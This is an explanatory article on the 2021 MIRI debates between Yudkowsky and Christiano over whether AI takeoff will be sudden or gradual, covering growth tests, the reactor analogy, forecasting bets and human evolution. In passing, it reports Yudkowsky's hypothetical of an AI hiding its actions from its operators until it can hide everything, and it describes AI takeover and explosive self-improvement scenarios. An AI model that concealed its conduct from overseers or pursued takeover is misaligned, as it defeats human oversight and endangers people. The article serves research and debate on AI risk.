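# The 2021 MIRI–Christiano debates: does general intelligence in AI arrive late and suddenly, or gradually?

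## The conversations and the question they disputed

Between September and November 2021, a small group of researchers argued in an online chatroom about how artificial intelligence would match and then exceed human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI, hosted the conversations and published the logs. Much of the argument concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle roughly the range of problems people can, including problems nobody built it for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought AGI might well arrive abruptly, in a world that earlier AI had not changed much. Paul Christiano expected AI to grow more useful step by step, so that weaker systems would transform the world before the most powerful ones existed.

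### The people and the logs

Christiano had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. In this field, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The sequence page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the affiliations of the other main speakers: Ajeya Cotra worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah at DeepMind, while Richard Ngo had moved to OpenAI by the time the logs came out. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, and Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, took part too, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, added comments. According to Bensinger's sequence page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger also edited and posted the logs.

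MIRI describes the transcripts in its index as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The series opened on 5 September with Ngo and Yudkowsky discussing how hard alignment is. Takeoff came up because Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano's 2018 essay. On the afternoon of 14 September, Yudkowsky began typing comments on it, heading by heading, and continued for more than four and a half hours. Christiano joined at 10:15 p.m., and the two argued until after midnight. The dispute continued in five more logs.

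| Held in 2021 | Main speakers | Matter bearing on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", then a live debate |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | What each view predicts; more computation versus new designs, in AI and in brains |
| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extending trend lines; AI's future economic effects |
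| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have small effects; concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | Most of the group | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games; near-term predictions; human intelligence |

MIRI (2021) posted the first of these conversations on 22 November, before the last had finished. The final batch came out at the end of February 2022, according to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), and several participants took questions from the public on 2 March, as announced in *AI views and disagreements AMA* (2022). For checking the forecasts, the date that matters is when they were written. In September 2021, the language model the participants all referred to was OpenAI's GPT-3, from the year before. OpenAI's code-writing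 model Codex had been available for a few weeks (Yudkowsky had not tried it), and ChatGPT was more than a year away.

The logs are hard to read, partly because the two men kept failing to recognise their own views in each other's words. Within ten minutes of the live debate's start, Yudkowsky told Christiano, "You think in a different language than I do." In the closing public discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, Christiano attributed the difficulty to moderate differences in how they think and large ones in how they communicate. He added that he had entered the argument because he felt Yudkowsky was overselling a way of thinking about the future. Some of the apparent disagreement in the transcripts comes from the two men using words differently, especially "takeoff".

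### The debate of 2008

Yudkowsky had already debated a version of this question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky described their question in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. They called this "foom". In the 2021 logs, "FOOM" means an AI improving itself very rapidly to superhuman ability.

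Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to let it dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's team, which built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s and explicitly aimed to use computer tools to make better computer tools. Engelbart saw the future of computing about as clearly as anyone could have, but his team displaced nobody, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

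Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what matters about minds. He proposed that "recursivity" was one reason human brains took over the planet and Engelbart's team did not. Recursivity is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving that competitor. An AI that redesigns itself would have high recursivity.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who followed the 2008 debate as a reader, reviewed it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). By his account, Hanson expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades or longer, with no single moment when it happened. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than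 brain copying. By 2021, the leading gradualist in these circles was Christiano.

Yudkowsky wrote that "Takeoff Speeds" seemed to reflect the same outlook as Hanson's side of the old debate, and that events since then had gone further in his own direction than he had predicted. Christiano disputed this reading of events in his first message of the live debate. He said that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, now looked "much more wrong than right", and he offered to bet on 2025.

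### "Takeoff Speeds" and the four-year doubling test

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A "fast" takeoff is short, and the world changes little beforehand; a "slow" one takes longer, and AI changes the world a great deal along the way. MIRI's index and the newcomers' introduction in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* use "hard" and "soft" instead. Christiano wrote in 2018 that even his slow version would take only a few years, and one early reader complained that the name suggested decades of life among human-level robots.

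Christiano's basic case has two premises. The first is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first. The second is that a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. If both hold, something nearly as transformative comes before the extremely powerful AI. Most of the essay examines nine reasons people give for expecting a jump, including the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the chance that AGI depends on some undiscovered trick, and self-improvement. Christiano found none of them convincing. Yudkowsky objected as much to the essay's answers as to its structure, which treated smooth progress as the default and put the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. He could imagine an essay that did the reverse.

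Christiano proposed a measurable test for the disagreement. Takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For a doubling time of *T* years, the annual growth rate is 2^(1/*T*) − 1. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Slow takeoff therefore includes several years of growth far above anything now normal before growth becomes explosive, a stage that fast takeoff skips.

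The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, provided the economy does not shrink in the other three years. If the intervals could overlap, almost every possible future would therefore count as slow.

Christiano argued for the gradualist side but did not treat the outcome as settled. Alexander reports, with some surprise, that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In another exchange, Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky had in mind.

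Yudkowsky doubted that world output was the right thing to watch. "Takeoff Speeds" describes a fast scenario in which annual growth jumps from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected growth to stay at around 5 per cent until an AI killed everybody, leaving nobody to record output. He accepted the test only if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, and on those terms he was confident that no four-year doubling would come first.

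Part of the trouble is that "takeoff speed" covers two quantities. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI itself improves around and beyond human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows. FOOM is a claim about capabilities, but the four-year test measures impact. Capabilities can improve quickly while impact grows slowly if, for example, regulators keep a capable system off the market for years, and Yudkowsky expected a good deal of that. A long period of ordinary economic growth would therefore count against Christiano's forecast without showing that AI had stopped improving.

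### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano pointed out that the two camps largely agree about what happens once superintelligent AI exists, but disagree about the time before it. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI will already have remade the economy by then, so AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". This matters for planning, because superintelligence would arrive in a world where strange things are already happening if takeoff is slow, but in a world much like the present if it is fast.

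Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous. "Sooner" is true only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, and the two sides expect that at different times. For example, one forecaster might expect superintelligence in 2032 with little warning, while another expects large economic effects from 2035 and superintelligence in 2040. The second forecaster has AI transforming the world five years before superintelligence, and the first has no lead time. But the second forecaster's transformation still comes three calendar years after the first's. Yudkowsky complained that people who believe in slow takeoff usually believe in later dates too, so as of 2021 they were predicting large effects later.

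He was right about calendar dates. Christiano's sentence needs qualification unless the two forecasters agree on the year superintelligence arrives, and they seldom do. But the point Christiano wanted to make still holds, because it concerns the state of the world when the dangerous systems arrive, and for that purpose it makes sense to count back from their arrival.

### When, how suddenly, how dangerous

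Whether takeoff will be fast, whether AGI will arrive soon, and whether it will go badly are separate questions, and the participants disagreed about them to very different degrees. In the wider argument, people often assume that anyone who believes in fast takeoff also expects AGI to arrive soon and go badly.

"Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Cotra had written a long report that estimated the date by comparing the computation needed to train an AI with various measures of computation in biology. Yudkowsky attacked the method in a fictional dialogue that MIRI included in the series, and Karnofsky defended the report in December. Someone can believe that AGI is forty years away and will then arrive within a week, or that it is five years away and will affect half the economy before it arrives. But when AGI arrives and how suddenly it does so are somewhat linked, because a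 gradual takeoff takes years. When Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055", Christiano said the forecast would have been wrong if the phrase meant engineering on the scale of a star, not just a world that felt crazy.

How suddenly AGI arrives affects how people can prepare for it. A gradual takeoff gives warning, so people can try safety methods on weaker systems and governments have time to react. If takeoff is sudden, there is little or no warning, and researchers have to finish the technical work beforehand, without trial and error on systems similar to AGI.

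The two men disagreed less about the danger than their tone suggests, since both thought advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Christiano said he worried about AI more than about engineered diseases. He thought wiping out humanity with a pathogen would take deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas people would have to make a deliberate effort to avoid creating powerful AI competitors with goals of their own. He called this risk "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", meaning that the speed hardly affects it. Yudkowsky traced much of the threat to AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted", but he did not think a slow takeoff would save anyone. He sketched a future in which crude AI doubles the world economy over four years, as Christiano's test requires, and added that everyone still dies. He and Soares later took the same position in the online supplement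 to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* treats very fast self-improvement as decently likely but unnecessary to their case, which needs only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world.

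## What each side claimed, and where they disagreed

Both men expected weaker AI to come before an AI that could FOOM. They disagreed about how much the weaker AI would be able to do and how long people would have it before then.

### Yudkowsky: a core that starts working late

Yudkowsky started from the fact that very general minds exist. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains later let people build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some fairly small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's makes a great many subjects learnable at once. The participants used "core of generality" to mean a compact set of mechanisms that, once assembled, lets a mind master many domains for which it was neither selected nor trained.

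On 5 November he described the core as something that "starts working when you get enough pieces together and they coalesce". In a September sketch of what the pieces might be, he suggested that chimpanzees already have perception with some control by imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for past episodes and physical skills. Adding some reflection would produce a human. The owners of an artificial version could also make it 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many chips, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then put more thought into AI design than its makers had, and could design something smarter. He offered this as one possible story and thought the real recipe might be simpler.

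A reader of the logs compared such a mind to a steam locomotive without pistons, which moves only as fast as people can push it. Once somebody fits the pistons, it accelerates to full speed and never spends a period running at a fifth of that speed. Another reader replied that the early steam engines were weak, wasteful pumps, and that it took a series of inventions before an engine could move its own weight. Yudkowsky allowed for a slow start. He pictured somebody adding a gear, after which things begin to happen, at first with humans still pushing, and then build up quickly. He contrasted this with a dial that somebody turns up every year, making things happen 50% faster each time.

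Christiano's 2018 argument assumed that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect on the world. Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step" and argued that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. He called a self-driving car that copes with 99 per cent of road situations "economically almost worthless". A team with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights does not necessarily have a machine that is 95 per cent as clever, and even a machine that is nearly as clever may behave quite differently. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide everything, because they would otherwise catch it. Regulation also limits how much a clever machine can affect the economy. Yudkowsky said developers could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an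 hour would save almost no time when getting permission to sell it takes years.

Steady progress on one measure can therefore look like a jump on another. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about progress on some benchmark. The same tripling from 66 to 200 changes everything in society.

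Yudkowsky also doubted that the decisive work would happen where most of the money was. He drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovation depends on "secrets", things that somebody could find out but that few people yet know. If the path to AGI is a secret of this kind, one group could spend $1 billion on it before anybody else had spent $100 million, even while the rest of the industry spent a trillion on something nearby. But he could also imagine that the path lay where the industry was already investing heavily, with dozens of rivals on it.

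He described the system that ends the world in three ways, joined by "and/or": the first to scale with computation, the first to reach the core, or the first to pass a critical threshold of self-improvement. A system could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Scaling means improving a model by adding computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) while keeping its design largely the same. Language models had been improving that way for several years by 2021, so the first description helps his argument only if he meant scaling up the core itself. An AI could also have the core but be too poor at AI research to pass the self-improvement threshold.

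### Christiano: a mediocre version first

On Christiano's gradual view, before anyone builds a system that can do something decisive, somebody will already have built others that can do it almost as well. If a prototype can end the world by FOOMing (improving itself explosively) in a day, then a system that needed a month existed years earlier and would already have ended the world.

Christiano thought that whether a technology causes a jump depends mainly on when people build the first version. If they build it only after the technology has become capable of something enormous, the first version causes a sudden, large change. If they build it earlier, it works poorly at first and improves over the years. He thought the second case was normal, because people start trying somewhat before success would be a very big deal. New ideas usually have small effects at first, and by the time they have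 large ones, they have grown into industries where many firms are making many improvements.

He also gave two rules about competition. A giant leap would surprise him on a problem where many people have been making slow, steady progress. And many people will generally be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. He described both rules as typical, with exceptions. They work because a problem that only one programmer has worked on still has easy gains left, and a large laboratory can collect them all at once. After thousands of people have competed over a problem, the easy gains are gone, and any single idea is small compared with the total.

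Christiano's forecast depends most on the premise that AGI will come out of the mainstream of AI research. When Yudkowsky asked whether his view needed this, instead of AGI coming from "a weird corner", Christiano agreed that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He did not think AI in 2021 was crowded enough to rule out jumps. He estimated annual research spending at about $10 billion for AI and about $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected trillions by the time that mattered. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if research spending leapt from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

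Yudkowsky replied that investors are not that far-sighted. That week, share prices were falling sharply around Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company whose troubles he had been reading about for several weeks. He argued that if some of the most heavily traded markets in the world can react late and violently, there is little reason to expect the people who fund AI to react early and smoothly. Christiano pointed out that the market as a whole had dropped 1.5 per cent since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the preceding two weeks. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings close to Evergrande itself. The example shows that prices can move late, but not that an entire industry would overlook a path to AGI.

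Bensinger raised a more basic objection. Whether there is an algorithm, different from current ones, that can do science at human level on modest hardware is a fact about computer science, and he could not see how the history of ships and bridges bears on it. Shulman answered that this history, which includes earlier computer science, shows how often a single idea produces an enormous gain when thousands of people are looking. He expected AI progress to speed up wildly once AI was helping to build AI, and he thought that expecting an unprecedented algorithmic leap at exactly the same moment added a "separate, additional miracle". His answer makes it less likely that the two would coincide by chance, but it has less force against Yudkowsky's own version, in which the leap sets off the acceleration.

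### The reactor analogy

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano wrote that before any AI is great at self-improvement, some AI will be mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered by comparing self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, where a small change in conditions can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

When an atom in a reactor splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new splittings that each one causes, so after *n* generations the number of splittings per generation has been multiplied by *k*ⁿ. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks that number to about 0.00005 of its starting value, while a factor of 1.001 makes it about 22,000 times larger. A 0.2 per cent difference in *k* therefore produces an almost 500 million-fold difference in the result. In the analogy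 with AI, *k* is the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. A tiny change in design could then take a system from improvements that die out to improvements that keep growing.

Alexander said in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the comparison confused him a bit. He noted that AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. He preferred to ask whether the second breakthrough takes longer than the first, because the easy ones are gone, or less time, because the AI is now smarter. But diminishing returns can have the same effect as losing neutrons. If each improvement makes possible another only 0.999 times as large, the total never exceeds 1,000 times the first improvement. If the factor is 1.001, the total grows without limit, so Alexander's objection doesn't rule out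 Yudkowsky's threshold.

The same arithmetic also partly supports Christiano. Near the threshold, the fizzling and runaway cases look alike for a long time. After 100 rounds, the improvements add up to about 95 times the first one in the fizzling case and 105 times in the runaway case. An AI that has only just passed the threshold also improves slowly. With *k* at 1.001, an improvement takes 693 rounds to double in size, or 13 years if each round takes a week. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden takeoff only if *k* soon rises well above 1 or the rounds are very short. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect this, since the owners of a working AI could give it more chips and run it faster, but these are additional premises that don't follow from the reactor analogy.

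Human researchers are a further complication because they keep adding ideas from outside, as a neutron source adds neutrons to a reactor. Below the threshold, a reactor with a steady source settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the output of the source alone, which is twice the output when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and 100 times when it is 0.99. If the *k* of AI rose gradually over several years, researchers would work twice as fast, then ten times as fast, before any AI could carry on without them. This is roughly what Christiano described. Yudkowsky's scenario requires *k* to skip these values or pass through them very quickly.

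Christiano's numbers were similar. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, because a much faster AI would have overtaken them earlier. He imagined AI's output doubling each year for several years while humans do the work, then in six months once AI takes over, then in three. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings from the six-month one onward fit into twelve months (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on), so growth becomes extremely fast without a jump.

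### How long between a two-year FOOM and a two-hour one?

On 21 September, Cotra framed the disagreement as a question about time. She noted that Yudkowsky had given a range for how long AI would take to go from subhuman to superhuman, from two hours in the middle of a FOOM to a couple of years if progress resembled the scaling of DeepMind's Go programs. Christiano believed it would take roughly a couple of years. He said "no way" to two hours, because an AI that can FOOM in two hours must come after one that can FOOM in two years. "Well, we surely agree there!" Yudkowsky answered. They disputed whether the two-year system would come more than two years earlier, and so finish before the two-hour system existed, or late enough that the faster system could overtake it.

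Christiano suggested plotting how long each AI would take to FOOM. His natural guess was that this time halves each year. Going from two years (17,520 hours) to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate a system that takes two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that takes two years. For it to arrive within two years, as Yudkowsky's order of events requires, the time must halve at least every 1.8 months.

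Even if the time to FOOM halved every 1.8 months, the two-hour system would not finish first, because on a smooth curve slower systems would exist earlier. Suppose the time to FOOM halves every *H* months and somebody starts each system as soon as it exists. Waiting for a faster system brings the finish forward only until the time to FOOM has fallen to *H*/ln 2, or about 1.44 × *H*. After that, the wait is longer than the time it saves. The first system to finish therefore takes about 17 months if *H* is a year, and about two and a half months if *H* is 1.8 months. A two-hour system finishes first only if the time halves about every hour and a half, which for practical purposes means there is a threshold with nothing usable just below it.

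Yudkowsky thought a system needed some minimum ability to FOOM. If the time needed to FOOM halves each year, a system built 30 years too early would take 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as long, and he did not believe GPT-3 would FOOM even with that much time. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would go on producing web pages forever. But he thought being able to FOOM was largely separate from wanting to, and that the minimum ability was probably not hard to reach. He expected that GPT-5 would FOOM if asked, but would take a long time.

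Cotra then restated the difference in terms of how long a system would take to FOOM. Both men thought that this time was infinite for some systems, which would never FOOM, and that at some point it would become finite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and keep falling. Christiano replied that this was "probably the main important disagreement". It is the clearest crux in the logs, meaning a question whose answer would change a participant's conclusion.

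Nobody can measure this number in a real system. Christiano remarked that building an AI able to FOOM would be a big engineering project, and that no one was attempting it because the result would be uselessly slow. The closest observable measure is how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander argued that this process had already begun, because OpenAI's Codex probably made such work slightly easier. He wrote that Yudkowsky has to assume a period in which AI helps a little, then a wide gap in which better technology brings no further help, and then superintelligence. Alexander thought this prediction was more specific and so needed its own evidence, just as a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs a reason to expect a huge cliff just out of sight. That seems a fair way to assign the burden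 of proof, provided one accepts that progress so far has been gradual. Yudkowsky did not accept this, mainly because of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### Track records without bets

Much of the bad temper in the logs came from Yudkowsky's earlier remark that the kind of people who found "Takeoff Speeds" persuasive had been caught unprepared by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2. Christiano took this as a claim about track records and asked Yudkowsky to back it. He offered to bet on practically any topic Yudkowsky chose, including the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), robotics, wages, the size of industries and the price of computation.

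Yudkowsky mostly declined to make distinctive predictions about the years before AGI. "I don't think I know a lot about the before-end-of-days," he said. He claimed to know something about where events end up, but little about how they get there. For the next few years, he said, he and Christiano would both do what a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) does, and largely extend existing trends. Christiano replied that in that case neither of them could claim a better track record. If their methods give the same answers to every question that anyone can check before the end, past events cannot have favoured either method. He was happy to argue about AGI on the merits, or to bet, but he objected to the claim that reality kept surprising people like him.

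Christiano was right on this point. People who cannot predict the near future are not at fault, but they should not claim credit for surprises afterwards. Yudkowsky's memory of one such surprise also looks doubtful. He recalled superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but on the eve of the match, forecasts on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus stood at 65 and 64 per cent. He may have had other forecasts in mind.

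Yudkowsky argued in his defence that jumps are real but nobody can predict where the next will come. He could not have picked out Go in 2015, so a fair bet would have to cover many trends. Cotra proposed such a bet, on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky accepted the idea in principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He expected them both to base their estimates on how often trends had broken in the past and arrive at the same number. He also expected benchmarks to stay on trend because people work to raise the scores, whether or not the AI is getting smarter.

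A basket of trends is nevertheless the right design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Yudkowsky gives any one trend a 20 per cent chance of a jump in any one year, and Christiano gives it 10 per cent. A jump is then twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, and a year without one is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely on Christiano's, so about six quiet results cancel one jump. Neither man can win by pointing to a single dramatic event, because someone has to count the quiet results too. Yudkowsky later said something close to this, that if progress is jerky, Christiano should gain a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky should win back more once every year or two.

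The bets they discussed were also awkward to settle. Christiano expected world output to grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe, so Yudkowsky could win that bet only if the world ended first. For coding assistants, Christiano forecast that income would double every year. Yudkowsky was tempted to bet on "literally anything else", but worried that competition might keep income low even if the tools became very valuable. He did offer one general prediction, that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano too expected this to take years, rather than the decades it had taken in Go and chess, so the prediction did not distinguish their views either. They eventually agreed on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

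### Signs of each world

With so few bets, Yudkowsky suggested working backwards from each man's picture of the last years before AGI. They could ask which events would make a person feel they were living in one picture rather than the other, even if neither picture strictly ruled those events out. The participants called the two pictures the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse". For each man's picture, the table below lists the signs that his opponent conceded.

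| | Yudkowsky: would favour Christiano | Christiano: would favour Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | More than $50 billion in a single AGI project (weakly); $10 trillion (strongly) | AI as a whole growing slowly, or staying small |
| Economic effect | World output growing 10 per cent in a year, clearly because AI is everywhere | AI that looks very smart but adds little value |
| Factories | A company gearing up to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and mined materials | AI able to run a factory that builds factories, with little use or only mild economic effects |
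| Programmers | Ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year | AI that can fully replace programmers, while investment in improving it stays small |
| Technical progress | Income from coding assistants rising along a smooth curve | A sharp break in how performance improves with model size, or one new design worth as much as a tenfold larger model |

Some of these signs would be stronger evidence than others. Yudkowsky guessed that spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, whereas spending of $50 billion should only "weakly" make an onlooker think of Christiano. He also complained that Christiano had given no dates, so nobody could say Christiano was wrong merely because the signs had not appeared yet, even though he could be proved right when they did.

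Yudkowsky looked for evidence that could support his view while there was still time to act on it. He suggested that a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved in 2021, before the world economy had sped up much. Such a proof would earn little money, so Christiano's account of growing profits and investment didn't particularly predict it. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof coming before sustained growth of 7 per cent a year at one in three. At those odds, the proof would be modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view and fall well short of refuting Christiano's.

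They agreed that some other events would not help settle the disagreement. Neither expected an AI to pass a rigorous Turing test, in which skilled judges try hard to tell the machine from a person, until the transformation was well under way. Events could also match both columns of the table. If investment in AI reached hundreds of billions of dollars while the economy grew at its usual rate, that would match an entry in each.

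## Human evolution: the main evidence offered for a core

Humans are the only known general intelligence that developed from something less general, and Yudkowsky relied on human evolution as evidence more than on any invention. He and Christiano first argued about it on 14 September, when Yudkowsky's commentary reached the part of "Takeoff Speeds" about chimpanzees.

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. Yudkowsky believed that some small change to an ape's brain makes many subjects learnable at once, and he based this on how natural selection works. Selection adds a limited number of genes to an animal whose existing genes had all been useful in an ape's life. It cannot have trained brains on subjects such as chemistry and metallurgy one at a time, because nobody practised them while the brain was evolving. He wrote that, among possible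 minds, a small change to the design can bring "a lump of capability out the other side".

If the premises are right, the human case shows that such changes exist, but not that AI developers will find one before weaker AI has transformed the economy. That would also require weaker systems to have little economic value, and Yudkowsky was less categorical about this. He allowed that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated corrections, had provided another way to gain ability in some subjects, because it picks up shallow patterns far faster than evolution can write anything into genes. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, could therefore beat a chimpanzee at many tasks while lacking its depth. He also expected generality to develop somewhat differently when people were aiming for it.

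Yudkowsky did not spell out in detail what changed between chimpanzees and humans. Ngo asked him how they should proceed, given that Yudkowsky thought explaining his model of the difference directly would be the wrong move. The others mostly had to argue about the change based on its effects.

Bensinger also drew on the human case in doubting that the history of other technologies bears on AI. In the forecasting discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he compared people who consult that history while "inventing a new human" to a customer in a bookshop who worries that most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that this assumes human-level intelligence differs in kind from existing AI. He saw no such difference between the brain and an ordinary image-recognition network, so he kept his illustrative starting estimate of 5 per cent for an unprecedented jump.

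### What evolution selected for

"Takeoff Speeds" already contained Christiano's main reply. He wrote that chimpanzees are nearly useless for human purposes because nothing ever selected them to be useful. The measure a process optimises tends to change smoothly, while other measures can jump. Evolution optimises fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, whereas AI developers optimise usefulness, so the usefulness of AI should rise smoothly.

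Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He objected that Christiano had pointed out a difference between the two cases and assumed that it restored smooth progress, without deriving any curve that relates effort to results. A commenter on *continuing the takeoffs debate*, an earlier discussion on the forum LessWrong, had put Christiano's case more sharply, arguing that the optimiser's target matters, not its cleverness. On this account, evolution did not select for culture because culture did little for fitness in the short run. But culture is very useful, so developers who judged AI by its usefulness would favour it from the start, even if they were as blind as evolution.

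This is a good answer to the claim that AI must jump because humans did. But developers who aim at usefulness will find a partly general mind early only if such a mind is possible and worth having. Yudkowsky doubted that the mechanisms underlying intelligence allow for one. The evolutionary record cannot settle this, because animals were never selected for the kind of usefulness developers aim at.

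Christiano also guessed that humans were the species that took off because they were smart enough to do so over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution needed to improve their brains noticeably. He reasoned that a smarter successor would have overtaken humans if they had been slower, while a less intelligent ancestor would have taken off first if they had been faster. He applied the same reasoning to AI overtaking human researchers, though he was less sure of the evolutionary case.

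The two also disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted the human takeoff. Christiano thought that an observer 20,000 years ago could have seen change speeding up, with brains growing over millions of years and culture changing over hundreds of thousands, then tens of thousands. Yudkowsky thought this was clear only in hindsight. He said a gradualist watching at the time would have noted that handaxes were far less impressive than livers and wasp stings. Christiano called this a useful perspective but did not see how it favoured Yudkowsky's conclusion.

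### Cheetahs and the "pile of G"

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to evolution on 4 November, when Yudkowsky told a story about how investors could overlook the path to AGI. In the story, brains are factories for a product he called G. G can produce other things, but it takes a lot of G to produce anything better than competitors have. As late as 1,000 years ago, the fastest creatures on Earth were still not human. An ordinary investor who owned Cheetahs Inc. and could copy any rival's tricks would have envied falcons, kept working on muscles and tendons, and ignored Humans Inc. until very late. Investors in AI might likewise fund factory robots, while the research leading to AGI stayed small because it could not yet run a better robot.

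In Christiano's reading of the story, selection on cheetahs stands for people tinkering with robots, selection on humans for people building AGI, and the invention of the car for the moment when AGI makes a better robot. He accepted that this moment could come late. But the story has no counterpart to an AI that replaces the people who design robots, which he said was "where all of the action and disagreement is". He pointed out that humans are very good at breeding animals. In a fairer version, the question would be why Cheetahs Inc. did not use human intelligence to improve its breeding.

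Yudkowsky said that an AI able to replace robot designers sounded like the end of the world, or something that would come after it. He said that if AI repeated human history exactly, it would become able to build more profitable robots one hour before it could take over the world, though this was not his median estimate. Christiano answered that even if AGI came from a separate branch of technology, a mediocre version would be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research and would attract heavy investment years before a great version existed.

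Christiano made the stronger argument in this exchange. The cheetah story shows that a general mind can stay uncompetitive for a long time in a market that rewards something else, but not that such a mind is useless to researchers. Running speed also depends mostly on the body, and human brains were useful in other ways much earlier. For example, people reached Australia around 50,000 years ago, and most of its largest animals later died out, although researchers still dispute how much people and climate each contributed.

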